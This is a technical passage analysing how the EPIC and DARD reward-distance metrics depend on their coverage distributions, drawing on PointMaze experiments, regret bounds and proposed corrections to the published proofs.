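Gleave and colleagues use Proposition 4.3 to recommend that D_S and D_A have broad support, spreading probability over many states and actions. The influence of one transition's reward is proportional to D_A(u)D_S(x'), where u is the action taken and x' is the state where the transition ends, so broad distributions keep any single reward value from having much effect. On a grid of nine cells with five actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 on one transition changes EPIC's shaping by at most 0.025. If D_S instead put half its probability on the cell where that transition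 ends, the maximum change would be at least 0.1.

Their advice for D, by contrast, is to cover plausible transitions broadly and leave out impossible ones. A user can do this because D is a distribution over whole transitions. D_S is a distribution over single states, so leaving a state out of D_S removes its possible transitions from the averages along with its impossible ones.

Proposition 4.3 concerns one wrong value, but a learned reward may be wrong on most impossible transitions. In a corridor of 100 cells where the agent can stay or move one cell, only 298 of the 10,000 pairs of cells are possible transitions. With a uniform D_S, about 97% of the values in EPIC's averages come from transitions the agent can never make.

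Whether broad support helps then depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, with mean zero and a similar size, averaging over 97 impossible next cells reduces them to about a tenth. If the model overestimates every impossible transition by the same amount, m(x) rises by nearly the same amount in every cell, and this has little effect on the correlation. The damaging errors are systematic and vary from state to state. For example, if the error grows with the length of the jump, cells at the ends of the corridor get larger errors in m(x) than cells in the middle, because their jumps are longer on average. A broader D_S doesn't remove this pattern and may make it worse by bringing in longer jumps.

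### States that neither distribution includes

Narrowing D_S to avoid unreliable values can leave out too many states. Gleave and colleagues warn that if a state is absent from both D_S and D, its reward has no effect on the distance.

Suppose the line also has a state 4, next to state 3, and R_C is identical to R_A except that it gives a reward of 100 for the step from 3 to 4. This step is possible, and an agent trained on R_C should go back and forth between 3 and 4 instead of staying in 3. If D still contains only the original seven transitions and D_S is uniform over states 1 to 3, no calculation uses the 100, so the EPIC distance between R_A and R_C is 0.

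Including state 4 in D_S is enough to reveal the difference. With D_S = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) and the same D, the value of 100 raises the average reward for leaving state 3 by 10. This changes the canonical rewards of transitions into and out of state 3, and the distance rises to 0.45, although D still contains no transition to state 4.

A user who takes D_S from the recorded transitions in D can't get this warning, because any state missing from the recordings is missing from both distributions. It can therefore be worth choosing D_S separately and including states that the recorded policy never reached. *STARC* requires D_S and D_A to give every state and action some probability. Removing shaping doesn't require this, but in *STARC*'s version of EPIC, full support ensures that every disagreement between two rewards enters the correlation directly.

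With a learned reward, adding state 4 to D_S also adds the model's values for jumps from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 4 to the averages. These jumps are impossible, so no training data could have corrected those values. If D_S draws states 1 and 3 equally often, the averages give a jump from 1 to 4 the same weight as the real step from 3 to 4. The distance of 0.45 between R_A and R_C comes from a reward the agent could collect, and the distance of 0.40 between R_A and R_B comes from one it could not, but a reader can't tell this from the distances alone.

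## How far do EPIC distances move in experiments when the distribution changes?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC's sensitivity to its distributions in PointMaze, where a point mass must go around a wall to reach a goal. They used transitions from three policies to measure the EPIC distance between each of four learned rewards and the true reward. Each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two across the policies, and the four rewards stayed in the same order, so they concluded that EPIC is robust to the choice of coverage distribution. But the distance for a fifth reward, which they designed to mislead, ranged from almost 0 to about 0.4.

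### The PointMaze experiment

The first policy chose its actions uniformly at random, which gives a wide variety of transitions. The second was an expert trained on the true reward, and its transitions are mostly near the goal. The third, the mixture, switched between the random policy and the expert with a 5% chance at each step, so it followed each for about 20 steps at a time.

The recordings supplied D, D_S and D_A, so changing the policy changed all three distributions together.

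The researchers trained four reward models on synthetic data generated from the true reward. One learned by regression on the reward of each transition, and another from preferences between five-step trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations, one taking only the state as input and the other taking the state and the action. Because adversarial training gives variable results, the researchers ran it five times for each of these two models and kept the best run.

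The table gives the distances multiplied by 1,000, so uncorrelated rewards are about 707 apart. The last two columns show the average true return of policies trained on each reward, in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
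| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

(The true reward's distance from itself should be exactly 0, so the small values in the first row are probably rounding errors.)

The preference model's distance varied most, from 56.8 to 100. For all four learned rewards, the 95% confidence intervals lie within 1% of the mean, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between columns. These intervals cover only the error in measuring one trained model, not how much the distance would change if the model were trained again.

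The two baselines, NPEC and ERC, were more sensitive to the coverage distribution than EPIC. Under NPEC, the state-only adversarial model was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference model was with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage. The same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 under ERC and stayed between 5 and 8 under EPIC.

### How much stability do these numbers show?

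Large distances stay within a factor of two more easily than small ones, because no distance can exceed 1,000. The smallest distance for the state-and-action model was 776, so it could hardly have doubled. The state-only model's distance fell from 572 under random coverage to 404 under the mixture. This is a factor of only 1.4, but the corresponding correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.67.

The stable ranking is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the four models fall into two widely separated groups. Policies trained on the regression and preference models were near-expert, while those trained on the two adversarial models were poor. Under each coverage distribution, even the closer adversarial model is more than five times as far from the true reward as the preference model, so a twofold change in either distance could not have reversed their order.

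EPIC also kept the models within each group in the same order under all three policies, which is a harder test. ERC did too, even though its distances varied much more than EPIC's. NPEC swapped the two adversarial models under expert coverage, where its confidence intervals for them overlap widely.

Within the better group, the distances also didn't predict which reward would train the better policy. The preference model was two to three times as far from the true reward as the regression model, but policies trained on it did about as well as the regression model's in the original maze and better in the test maze.

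The results therefore support calling EPIC "robust" only in a limited sense. In this task, switching between three ordinary sources of data did not hide a large difference in quality between learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues varied the coverage distribution only in PointMaze, and used one distribution per environment for their hand-written rewards elsewhere.

A stable distance can also predict behaviour poorly. *STARC* proves that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have an EPIC distance above 0.

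### Which distribution caused the changes?

D, D_S and D_A changed together, so the three main columns can't show how much of the movement came from the averages. The adversarial models give a partial answer because neither takes the next state as an input. If the true reward has the form f(s, a) + g(s'), then D_S has no effect on either model's distance. A reward for being close to the goal, minus a penalty for effort, would have this form.

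In that case, the state-only model's fall from 572 to 404 must come from changes in D or D_A. The averages could matter more for the regression and preference models if their networks combine s and s' in ways that the true reward does not. The experiment did not change D_S while holding D fixed, so it does not directly measure the effect described in the previous section.

### Mirage, a reward designed to mislead

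Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it gives more reward than at the goal. This state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. A policy trained on Mirage does badly, with a return of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the test maze.

| Coverage | EPIC distance of Mirage × 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 | 3.49 to 35.2 |
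| Expert | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Mixture | 397 | 381 to 414 |

Under expert coverage, Mirage's estimated distance from the true reward is 0.05, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. Under random coverage, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the four learned models. Someone choosing among the five rewards by EPIC distance would have picked Mirage in both cases. Under the mixture, Mirage is about as far from the true reward as the state-only adversarial model is.

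The expert almost never goes near the mirage because it isn't on the way to the goal. The random policy rarely gets round the wall. The mixture often follows the expert past the wall and then wanders away from the goal while acting at random.

Switching policies within a trajectory is important here. Pooling random trajectories with expert ones would have made visits to the mirage even rarer than in the random data, because the expert almost never goes there.

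A rough calculation shows how quickly a rare error disappears from the distance. Suppose a reward adds a bonus b on a small fraction p of transitions, and the bonus is uncorrelated with the true reward, whose standard deviation is σ. As long as the distance is small, it is approximately

b√p/(2σ)

If the agent visits the bonus a hundred times less often, the distance falls to a tenth of its previous value. Few visits also make the estimate noisy, which probably explains the wide interval under random coverage.

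If the bonus depends only on the agent's position, adding the mirage state to D_S alone would not have solved the problem. Such a bonus raises the average reward for leaving every state by the same amount, or raises it only for leaving the mirage. In both cases, the distance changes only if D includes transitions into or out of the mirage. By contrast, the reward of 100 for stepping from state 3 to state 4 in the previous section changed the average for state 3, which was already in D.

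### Poor coverage on purpose

Gleave and colleagues also tried four coverage distributions that they expected to work badly:

- Shuffled: they drew states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's recordings, which produces physically impossible transitions.
- Gaussian: they drew each component of s and s' independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and drew the actions uniformly.
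- Jail: the random policy acted inside a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away.
- Bad policy: a policy went to the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward | Shuffled | Gaussian | Jail | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| Adversarial, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
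| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With these cases included, the regression model's distance ranges from 26.1 to 705, a factor of 27, while the adversarial models' distances still vary by less than a factor of two. Poor coverage can increase the distance of an accurate reward more than that of the adversarial models, which were already far from the true reward.

Shuffling is the only change that affects D but not D_S or D_A, because the shuffled transitions have the same states and actions as the random recordings and only the pairing differs. The EPIC distance rises from 35.8 to 128 for the regression model and from 68.7 to 147 for the preference model, but hardly changes for the adversarial models. This is consistent with their inputs, which don't include the next state, so an unusual pair of states can't produce an unusual reward.

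EPIC's averages include the same kind of impossible pair, even when D contains only real transitions. The regression model is noticeably less accurate on such pairs, as the shuffled result shows. Its distance under ordinary random coverage is still only 35.8, so most of those errors must have cancelled in the averages or shifted every state by a similar amount.

*STARC* defines EPIC with s, a and s' drawn independently in the correlation as well, so its definition would give the distances in the shuffled column for these recordings. Under that definition, the regression model is more than three times as far from the true reward.

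The Gaussian distribution covers a wide range of states but matches the maze poorly, so some of its distances reflect positions or speeds that the agent may never reach. It also fails to expose Mirage, giving it a distance of 0.06. A distribution can give every state some probability and still give almost none to the states where two rewards disagree.

The jail contains no impossible transitions, yet the regression model's distance there is 705, which means a correlation close to 0. This is probably because the true reward varies little within such a small square. The Pearson correlation divides by each reward's standard deviation, so an error that is small compared with reward differences across the maze can be large compared with those inside the jail.

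For example, under random coverage, an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation 7% of the true reward's would give a distance of 35.8. If the error stays the same and the true reward's standard deviation falls to a twentieth of its original value, the distance rises to about 460.

Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes under only one of these distributions, NPEC's under two, and ERC's in every case. Their own figures show EPIC's ranking changing under two:

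| Coverage | Order, from closest to furthest |
|---|---|
| Random, expert and mixture | Regression, preferences, state only, state and action |
| Shuffled and Gaussian | The same |
| Jail | Preferences, state and action, regression, state only |
| Bad policy | Regression, preferences, state and action, state only |

Sampling noise can't explain the swap under the bad policy, because the estimates of 669 and 710 have intervals less than 1 wide. The swap has little practical importance, since both rewards train poor policies. The change in the jail is more serious because it puts an adversarial model ahead of the regression model.

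The corrected count also removes EPIC's apparent advantage over the baselines on this test. NPEC's ranking changes under the same two distributions as EPIC's. ERC needs complete episodes, so the team could compute it only for the jail and the bad policy, and its ranking changes under both. EPIC's advantage in PointMaze is therefore that its distances vary less under ordinary coverage. These four cases do not show that its ranking is more reliable under bad coverage.

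The Mirage result supports Gleave and colleagues' advice to cover plausible transitions broadly. The jail and expert distributions are too narrow, while the Gaussian distribution puts much of its probability on transitions that cannot happen. But the mixture worked partly because the expert policy could get around the wall to the states beyond it. A user without a good policy would need another way to reach those states.

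### Errors that nobody designed

Learned rewards can contain errors like Mirage's by accident. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* trained rewards from preferences on a 20 × 20 grid, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half. The agent should stay inside. The policy that supplied trajectories for comparison, called the sampler, mostly stayed inside, so the reward network had little data about the outside. The network gave some of the unfamiliar states very high rewards.

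The study then trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards. Some did better than the sampler, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With five reward networks averaged, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. A coverage distribution taken from the sampler would mostly miss the unreliable states in the outside half, much as coverage from the expert missed the mirage.

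The study computed EPIC distances under two coverage distributions, one uniform and one from a nearly optimal policy. On grids, the learned and true rewards depend only on the current state, so any difference between the two distances must come from the coverage distribution D.

On a 10 × 10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner, the EPIC distances between the learned rewards and the true reward began to rise after 400,000 timesteps of training, but new policies trained on the learned rewards did not become noticeably worse. This may be because the agent needs only a reward that leads it to the right corner, while EPIC also counts errors that don't affect its route. The study does not compare the rise under the two coverage distributions, so it adds little evidence about how robust EPIC is to the choice of D.

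### Recent uses of EPIC

Two more recent robotics studies each report EPIC distances under only one kind of state distribution. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model on videos of robots, with EPIC as part of the training loss. It tests the model on states from a policy trained on expert demonstrations. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, the model's EPIC distance from the benchmark's hand-written reward is 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three other methods.

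On a real furniture-assembly task, the distance is only 0.07, but the reference there consists of labels for the stages of the task, and the training loss also used such labels. The study's rewards depend only on the state, so only a change in D could affect these distances, particularly if the rewards differ in states that a competent robot seldom reaches.

Nyanhongo and colleagues varied the amount of data, from 1 to 2,000 rollouts, instead of the policy that produced it. When they knew rewards only for the sampled transitions, the EPIC distance between two equivalent rewards was well above zero if the sample covered few of the possible transitions, and it fell as coverage grew. This problem comes from missing reward values. Gleave and colleagues avoided it because they could evaluate their reward models on any transition.

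*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and uses the results to revise the code. It measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, using 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance is about 0.2 for three of the four systems and about 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four other simulated control tasks, the distance is between 0.3 and 0.45 for the systems and 0.74 for random rewards.

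The distance clearly separates designed rewards from random ones, but it hardly predicts which designed reward will earn a better benchmark score. The rank correlation between distance and score is −0.08 on the first set of tasks and +0.08 on the second, although it ranges from −0.4 to 0.4 on individual tasks. Similarly, in PointMaze, EPIC separated the good rewards from the bad ones, but policies trained on the closer of the two good rewards were no better.

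The choice of coverage distribution may be part of the reason. A policy in training makes many transitions that a competent policy avoids, and the reward on those transitions can determine whether the policy improves. Repeating the measurement on transitions from partly trained policies would test this explanation.

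## What does a small EPIC distance guarantee, and under which coverage?

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret if the coverage distribution D includes the right transitions. A small distance is not enough by itself. Under expert coverage, the Mirage reward was only 0.00005 from the true reward, yet policies trained on it did badly.

Let π_A be an optimal policy for R_A and π_B an optimal policy for R_B. The regret is the return, measured by R_A, that the agent loses by following π_B instead of π_A. For finite sets of states and actions, Theorem 4.9 gives the limit

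regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the square root of the average of R_A² over D. K is any number such that, for every transition and every time step, the probability that π_A makes that transition at that step is at most K times the transition's probability under D, and the same holds for π_B. For example, if either policy is certain to make some transition at its first step and D gives that transition a probability of 1/50, K must be at least 50. If D gives zero probability to a transition that either policy can make, no K is large enough and the theorem does not apply.

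The condition on π_B is usually harder to meet. A policy trained on a flawed reward heads for the states where that reward is too high, and the user may not know which states those are. The best policy for Mirage goes to the mirage state, which the expert's recordings almost never include.

### From distance to regret

The proof has five steps.

1. Divide each canonical reward by its root-mean-square value, to get a standardised reward. If the canonical rewards have mean zero under D, the EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the two standardised rewards.
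2. An average absolute difference is never larger than a root-mean-square difference. The standardised rewards therefore differ by at most 2D_EPIC on average over D.
3. At each step, a policy meets an expected difference of at most K times that average. Adding up the discounted steps, its returns under the two standardised rewards differ by at most 2K D_EPIC/(1 − γ).
4. Under R_B's standardised reward, π_B does at least as well as π_A. Under R_A's, it can fall behind only by the sum of the two policies' differences, which is at most 4K D_EPIC/(1 − γ).
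5. Shaping doesn't change the gap between two policies' returns, so multiplying by the root-mean-square value of R_A's canonical reward turns this into regret under R_A. The canonical reward has four terms, each with a root-mean-square value of at most ‖R_A‖₂, so the multiplier is at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a version of steps 3 and 4 for the STARC distances, with the largest difference on any transition instead of the average over D. That version doesn't need K, because the largest difference bounds the difference on every transition a policy can visit. EPIC uses an average, so K has to account for a policy that visits only the transitions where the rewards differ most.

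### How small does the distance have to be?

A grid with nine cells and five actions has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. If D is uniform over them, K can be as high as 405. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC is

16 × 405 × 100 = 648,000

Suppose ‖R_A‖₂ equals the largest reward, r. Returns then lie between −100r and 100r, so no policy can lose more than 200r. The theorem's bound is below 200r only if the EPIC distance is below 200/648,000, or about 0.0003. The distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, almost 900 times that threshold.

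The threshold is 1/(8K) for any discount γ, because 1/(1 − γ) appears in both the limit and the largest possible regret. K can't be less than 1, so even perfect coverage would give a threshold of only 0.125. A sparse reward raises the threshold. If R_A is 1 on one of the 405 combinations and 0 elsewhere, ‖R_A‖₂ is about 0.05 and the threshold is about 0.003.

These worst-case figures allow for rewards that differ only on the few transitions that a policy repeats forever, and most pairs of rewards are not like that. In PointMaze, the regression reward produced near-expert policies at distances of 0.026 to 0.036. The theorem shows that regret must vanish as the distance goes to zero, but its bound is too loose to determine whether a distance of 0.03 is safe.

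### Broad coverage and its price

A uniform D keeps K finite under any dynamics, so the theorem can cover environments that nobody has seen yet. But any probability that D gives to impossible transitions leaves less for the possible ones, which raises K.

In the 100-cell corridor, for rewards that don't depend on the action, K can reach 10,000 if D is uniform over all pairs of cells, but only 298 if D is uniform over the possible transitions. If someone then adds a shortcut and the optimal policies use it, there is no finite K for the D that covers only the original transitions.

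Gleave and colleagues' advice to cover plausible transitions broadly is a compromise between these two risks. Their grid shows how easily a plausible transition can be left out, because D contains only moves that succeed. On a slippery grid, an agent may choose to go right and end up below, but D gives this transition no probability. The theorem can still apply here, but only because Path and Cliff don't depend on the action, so it is enough for D to include every move between neighbouring cells.

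The limit is tightest when D resembles the transitions that π_A and π_B make, but finding those policies requires the training that EPIC was meant to avoid. Even then, K may be well above 1, because it compares a single D with the policy's behaviour at each step. For example, a policy that repeats a fixed cycle of ten transitions needs K = 10 even if D exactly matches how often the policy makes each transition.

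This part of the theorem could be tighter. Step 3 uses only the discounted sum over all steps, so K could be defined by comparing D with each policy's discounted average distribution over time. If D were an equal mixture of the two policies' average distributions, K would be at most 2.

### Recorded transitions break an assumption

Step 1 requires the canonical rewards under D to have mean zero. Gleave and colleagues prove this for a product distribution, in which s and s' are drawn independently from D_S and a is drawn from D_A. In their experiments, they mostly took D from recorded behaviour, where the next state depends on the previous state and action.

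Taking D_S and D_A from the same recordings doesn't solve the problem. If the states before and after a step both have distribution D_S, the mean of the canonical reward is the average recorded reward minus the average reward for independently drawn states and actions. These two averages need not be equal, so the mean need not be zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues adapt the same proof to their own distance and make the related assumption that S and S' are identically distributed.

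Step 5 has the same weakness. With recorded transitions, ‖R_A‖₂ includes only rewards for things the agent did, while the canonical reward also contains averages over impossible transitions, which can be far larger.

In the three-state line, this can make the printed limit wrong. Let γ = 0.9, with D_S uniform and D uniform over the seven possible transitions. R_A gives 1 for arriving in state 3, and R_B gives 1 for arriving in state 1. An agent that starts in state 2 and follows R_B goes to state 1 and stays there. Under R_A it earns 0 when it could have earned 10, which is the maximum regret. Now suppose both rewards also give 1,000 for the impossible jump from state 1 to state 3.

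| | Original rewards | Both give 1,000 for the jump |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance | 0.84 | 0.0021 |
| ‖R_A‖₂ over D | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of R_A's canonical reward over D | 0.45 | 170 |
| Limit from Theorem 4.9, with K = 7 | 501 | 1.3 |
| Actual regret | 10 | 10 |

The jump gives both canonical rewards nearly the same huge potential in state 1, so they become almost perfectly correlated. Neither agent can make the jump, and their goals are still opposite. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.3 on the regret, but the actual regret is 10.

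A small change repairs the proof. Subtract from each canonical reward its mean under D and divide by its standard deviation under D. The Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the results, whatever D is. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so steps 2 to 4 work as before. In step 5, the multiplier is simply σ_A, the standard deviation of R_A's canonical reward under D:

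regret ≤ 4Kσ_A D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ)

On the line, this gives a regret limit of 106 for the original rewards and 101 with the jump. Both limits are correct, but neither is useful because the regret can't exceed 10. With the jump, the distance falls by a factor of almost 400, but σ_A rises by nearly as much, so the limit barely changes.

A small EPIC distance computed from recorded data therefore means little without σ_A, which depends on impossible transitions through the averages used in canonicalization. Reporting σ_A takes no extra computation, since it is already needed for the correlation. If R_A is the true reward and R_B a learned one, the limit depends only on the true reward's standard deviation. A hand-written true reward with sensible values on impossible transitions keeps σ_A moderate, whatever values the learned model assigns to them.

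### Continuous state spaces

In a continuous space, the optimal policy may follow a single path. If D has a smooth density over the whole space, it gives the transitions on that path zero probability. Changing the reward on those transitions alone can then produce any amount of regret without changing the EPIC distance, so no finite K exists.

Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that the rewards of any two transitions differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. A large error on the path must then extend to nearby transitions, which D can include. The assumption excludes some ordinary rewards, such as the sparse reward in their PointMass task, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent comes within 0.05 of the origin.

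The second ingredient is a measure of how far D is from the policy's transitions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The relaxed version, W_α, lets each region receive up to α times the probability D gives it. In a simplified example, transitions are points between 0 and 1, D is uniform, and the policy always stays at 0.5. The shortest move spreads the policy's probability evenly over an interval of width 1/α around 0.5, so W_α is 1/(4α). This is 0.25 when α = 1 and 0.0025 when α = 100.

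Theorem A.16 replaces K with α and adds a term for this mismatch:

regret ≤ 16‖R_A‖₂ [αD_EPIC/(1 − γ) + L Σ γᵗB_α(t)]

The sum runs over time steps t, and B_α(t) is the larger of the two policies' relaxed Wasserstein distances from D at that step. A larger α reduces the mismatch but increases the weight on the EPIC distance. In the example with points between 0 and 1, the best choice of α makes the bracket equal to √(L × D_EPIC)/(1 − γ), if D_EPIC is no more than L/4. Halving this bound therefore requires reducing the EPIC distance to a quarter of its value. If a finite K exists, setting α = K makes the mismatch zero and recovers the first theorem.

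The printed formula scales incorrectly. Multiplying both rewards by 0.001 reduces the regret by a factor of a thousand but the mismatch term by a factor of a million, because ‖R_A‖₂ and L both shrink. The proof applies the Lipschitz condition to the standardised rewards, so L must be the Lipschitz constant of those rewards, not of the original ones. With recorded transitions, σ_A must also replace 4‖R_A‖₂, as in the finite case. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses Theorem A.16 to bound the regret of policies trained with an EPIC-based penalty, so these corrections affect its guarantee too.

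For a fixed α, the mismatch term can stay positive even when the EPIC distance is 0. Theorem A.18 shows that regret still goes to zero with the distance if the space is bounded and the density of D is above some positive minimum everywhere, but it gives no rate. Recordings from a deterministic environment can't meet the density condition, because each state and action leads to only one next state.

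### No lower limit in every environment

A large EPIC distance does not guarantee a large regret. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards could do so in every environment. For example, if the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action, every policy earns the same return, and the regret is zero however different the rewards are.

This example works only for rewards that ignore the action. If R_A rewards pressing one button and R_B rewards pressing another, an agent that optimizes the wrong one does worse under any dynamics. But a general lower limit would have to hold for all pairs of rewards, so the pairs that ignore the action rule it out.

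The EPIC distance can also be above 0 for two rewards that rank all policies identically. *STARC* gives a pair for which this holds under every possible dynamics. One reward is 1 for taking action a in state 1 and staying there, and a small positive amount for taking a in state 1 and moving to state 2. The other reward swaps these two values. Both rewards are 0 for all other transitions. Under any dynamics, a policy scores higher on both rewards if it takes action a in state 1 more often, with earlier occasions counting for more.

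EPIC can assign a large distance to such a pair. With two states, two actions, uniform distributions, γ = 0.9 and a small value of 0.1, the distance is 0.70, about the same as for unrelated rewards. A user who rejected a learned reward because its distance from the true reward was 0.70 could therefore be rejecting a perfect substitute.

### Regret as a share of what was at stake

*STARC* also generalises the upper bound. Gleave and colleagues compare only optimal policies, which training rarely finds. The general version covers any two policies π₁ and π₂ where π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under R₂. Switching from π₁ to π₂ then reduces the return under R₁ by at most a constant times ‖R₁‖₂ times the EPIC distance, for all dynamics and starting states. This version uses product distributions that give every state and action some probability, so it avoids the problem with recorded transitions.

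*STARC* mainly objects to measuring regret relative to ‖R₁‖₂. Losing 10 points matters much more if the best and worst policies are 10 points apart than if they are 10,000 apart. *STARC* therefore calls a distance sound if regret is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst returns. It proves that EPIC is unsound under all dynamics. The proof starts with a reward and its negative, shrinks both, and adds the same large term to each. The term is chosen so that, under the given dynamics, it doesn't change how either reward ranks policies. The two rewards therefore still rank policies in opposite orders, but their canonical rewards become almost identical.

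The line with the 1,000-point jump is an example of this. Under *STARC*'s version of EPIC, with uniform distributions over all nine pairs of states, the distance between R_A and R_B is only about 0.0015, but the regret is everything the agent could have earned. The conditions of Theorem 4.9 are met here, and its limit on the regret is about 730 because ‖R_A‖₂ is 333.

Whether this counts against EPIC depends on where the agent will act. If someone made the jump possible, both rewards would make the agent repeat the same loop to collect the 1,000 points, and the regret would be zero. A distance close to zero is correct in that environment, but dangerously wrong for a user who knows that the jump will stay impossible. *STARC*'s own distances are sound and also give a lower bound on worst-case regret, but only for the dynamics used to compute them.

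EPIC does better on typical rewards than these worst cases suggest. *STARC* tested it on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments with 32 states and four actions, and found a correlation of 0.778 between the EPIC distance and the regret of optimal policies. The best-known STARC variant in the test, which uses the same kind of norm, reached 0.856.

The same test supports leaving impossible transitions out of D. When the researchers kept EPIC's canonical rewards but weighted each transition in the comparison by its probability under the dynamics, the correlation with regret rose from 0.778 to 0.823. The averages used to compute the canonical rewards still included impossible transitions, so the gain came only from reweighting the comparison.

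## How does DARD avoid impossible transitions, and what does it give up?

Suppose a home robot's reward model is trained on recordings of its movements, and EPIC then draws two positions on opposite sides of a room. The reward model returns a value for an instant jump between them, but the recordings contain no such jump, so training could not have corrected that value. Wulfe and colleagues use this example to argue that such values are probably arbitrary and that the errors carry over into the distance. DARD instead uses a model of the dynamics to choose the transitions it averages over, but it gives up EPIC's protection against changes in the dynamics.

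### Next states from a transition model

DARD keeps EPIC's four terms but draws the next states differently. Let T(s, a) be the transition model's distribution over next states. The transformed reward is

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

A comes from the action distribution D_A, S' from T(s, A) and S'' from T(s', A). S' is therefore a state the agent could have reached from s, and S'' is a state it could reach next from s'. The three averages do the following work:

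- γE[R(s', A, S'')] adds the discounted average reward for the steps available from s'.
- −E[R(s, A, S')] subtracts the average reward for the steps available from s.
- −γE[R(S', A, S'')] subtracts a discounted average over moves from the successors of s to the successors of s'.

The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between two transformed rewards on transitions drawn from the coverage distribution D. If the robot moves at most 5 cm per step, DARD's first two averages use only steps of up to 5 cm, whereas EPIC's averages include jumps across the whole room.

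Wulfe and colleagues still list a state distribution D_S in their definition, but no term samples from it. The transformed reward of a transition depends only on R, T, D_A and the transition itself. Adding recordings from another room changes D but not the transformed rewards of the old transitions, whereas EPIC's canonical rewards for those transitions would usually change.

EPIC's transformation is the special case of DARD's in which T always draws the next state from D_S, regardless of the current state and action. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the two transformations are equal when every action can lead from any state to any other state or back to the same one.

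DARD's last average also takes more computation than EPIC's because it differs between transitions. With 64 candidate actions and a deterministic model, computing it takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 reward evaluations per transition.

### Why shaping still cancels

Let R' be R plus the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Under realistic dynamics, the distribution of next states depends on the current state, so when DARD transforms R', it needs its last term to cancel the Φ terms that remain from the other three.

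| Term in C_T(R') | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R'(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R'(s', A, S'')] | γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R'(s, A, S')] | −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R'(S', A, S'')] | −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')] |

The first three rows sum to γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γE[Φ(S')], and the last row cancels this exactly. C_T(R') therefore equals C_T(R).

The proof needs S' to have the same distribution in both terms that contain it, and likewise S''. Neither distribution has to match the real environment, so, as Wulfe and colleagues point out, even a badly wrong transition model cannot make two equivalent rewards look different. As with EPIC, though, a wrong discount factor can. If the shaping used γ₁ instead of γ, a term (γ₁ − γ)(Φ(s') − E[Φ(S')]) remains.

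### Impossible jumps in the last average

The last term pairs S' with S'', which may not be reachable from S' in one step. If the agent can reverse its steps, it can get from S' to S'' by going back to s, then to s', then to S''. The two states can therefore be three steps apart, or 15 cm for the robot. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but argue that these transitions are still much closer to possible ones than EPIC's are. Nyanhongo and colleagues also identify this term as the most likely source of impossible transitions in DARD.

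Wulfe and colleagues illustrate DARD with an agent that moves up to 1 unit in either direction along a line. If all displacements are equally likely, then for a transition from position 1 to position 2, S' is uniform between 0 and 2 and S'' is uniform between 1 and 3. Half of the pairs (S', S'') are more than 1 unit apart and therefore impossible transitions, but none is more than 3 units apart. If EPIC drew states uniformly from a line 100 units long, 98% of its pairs would be impossible transitions, and the two states in a pair would be 33 units apart on average.

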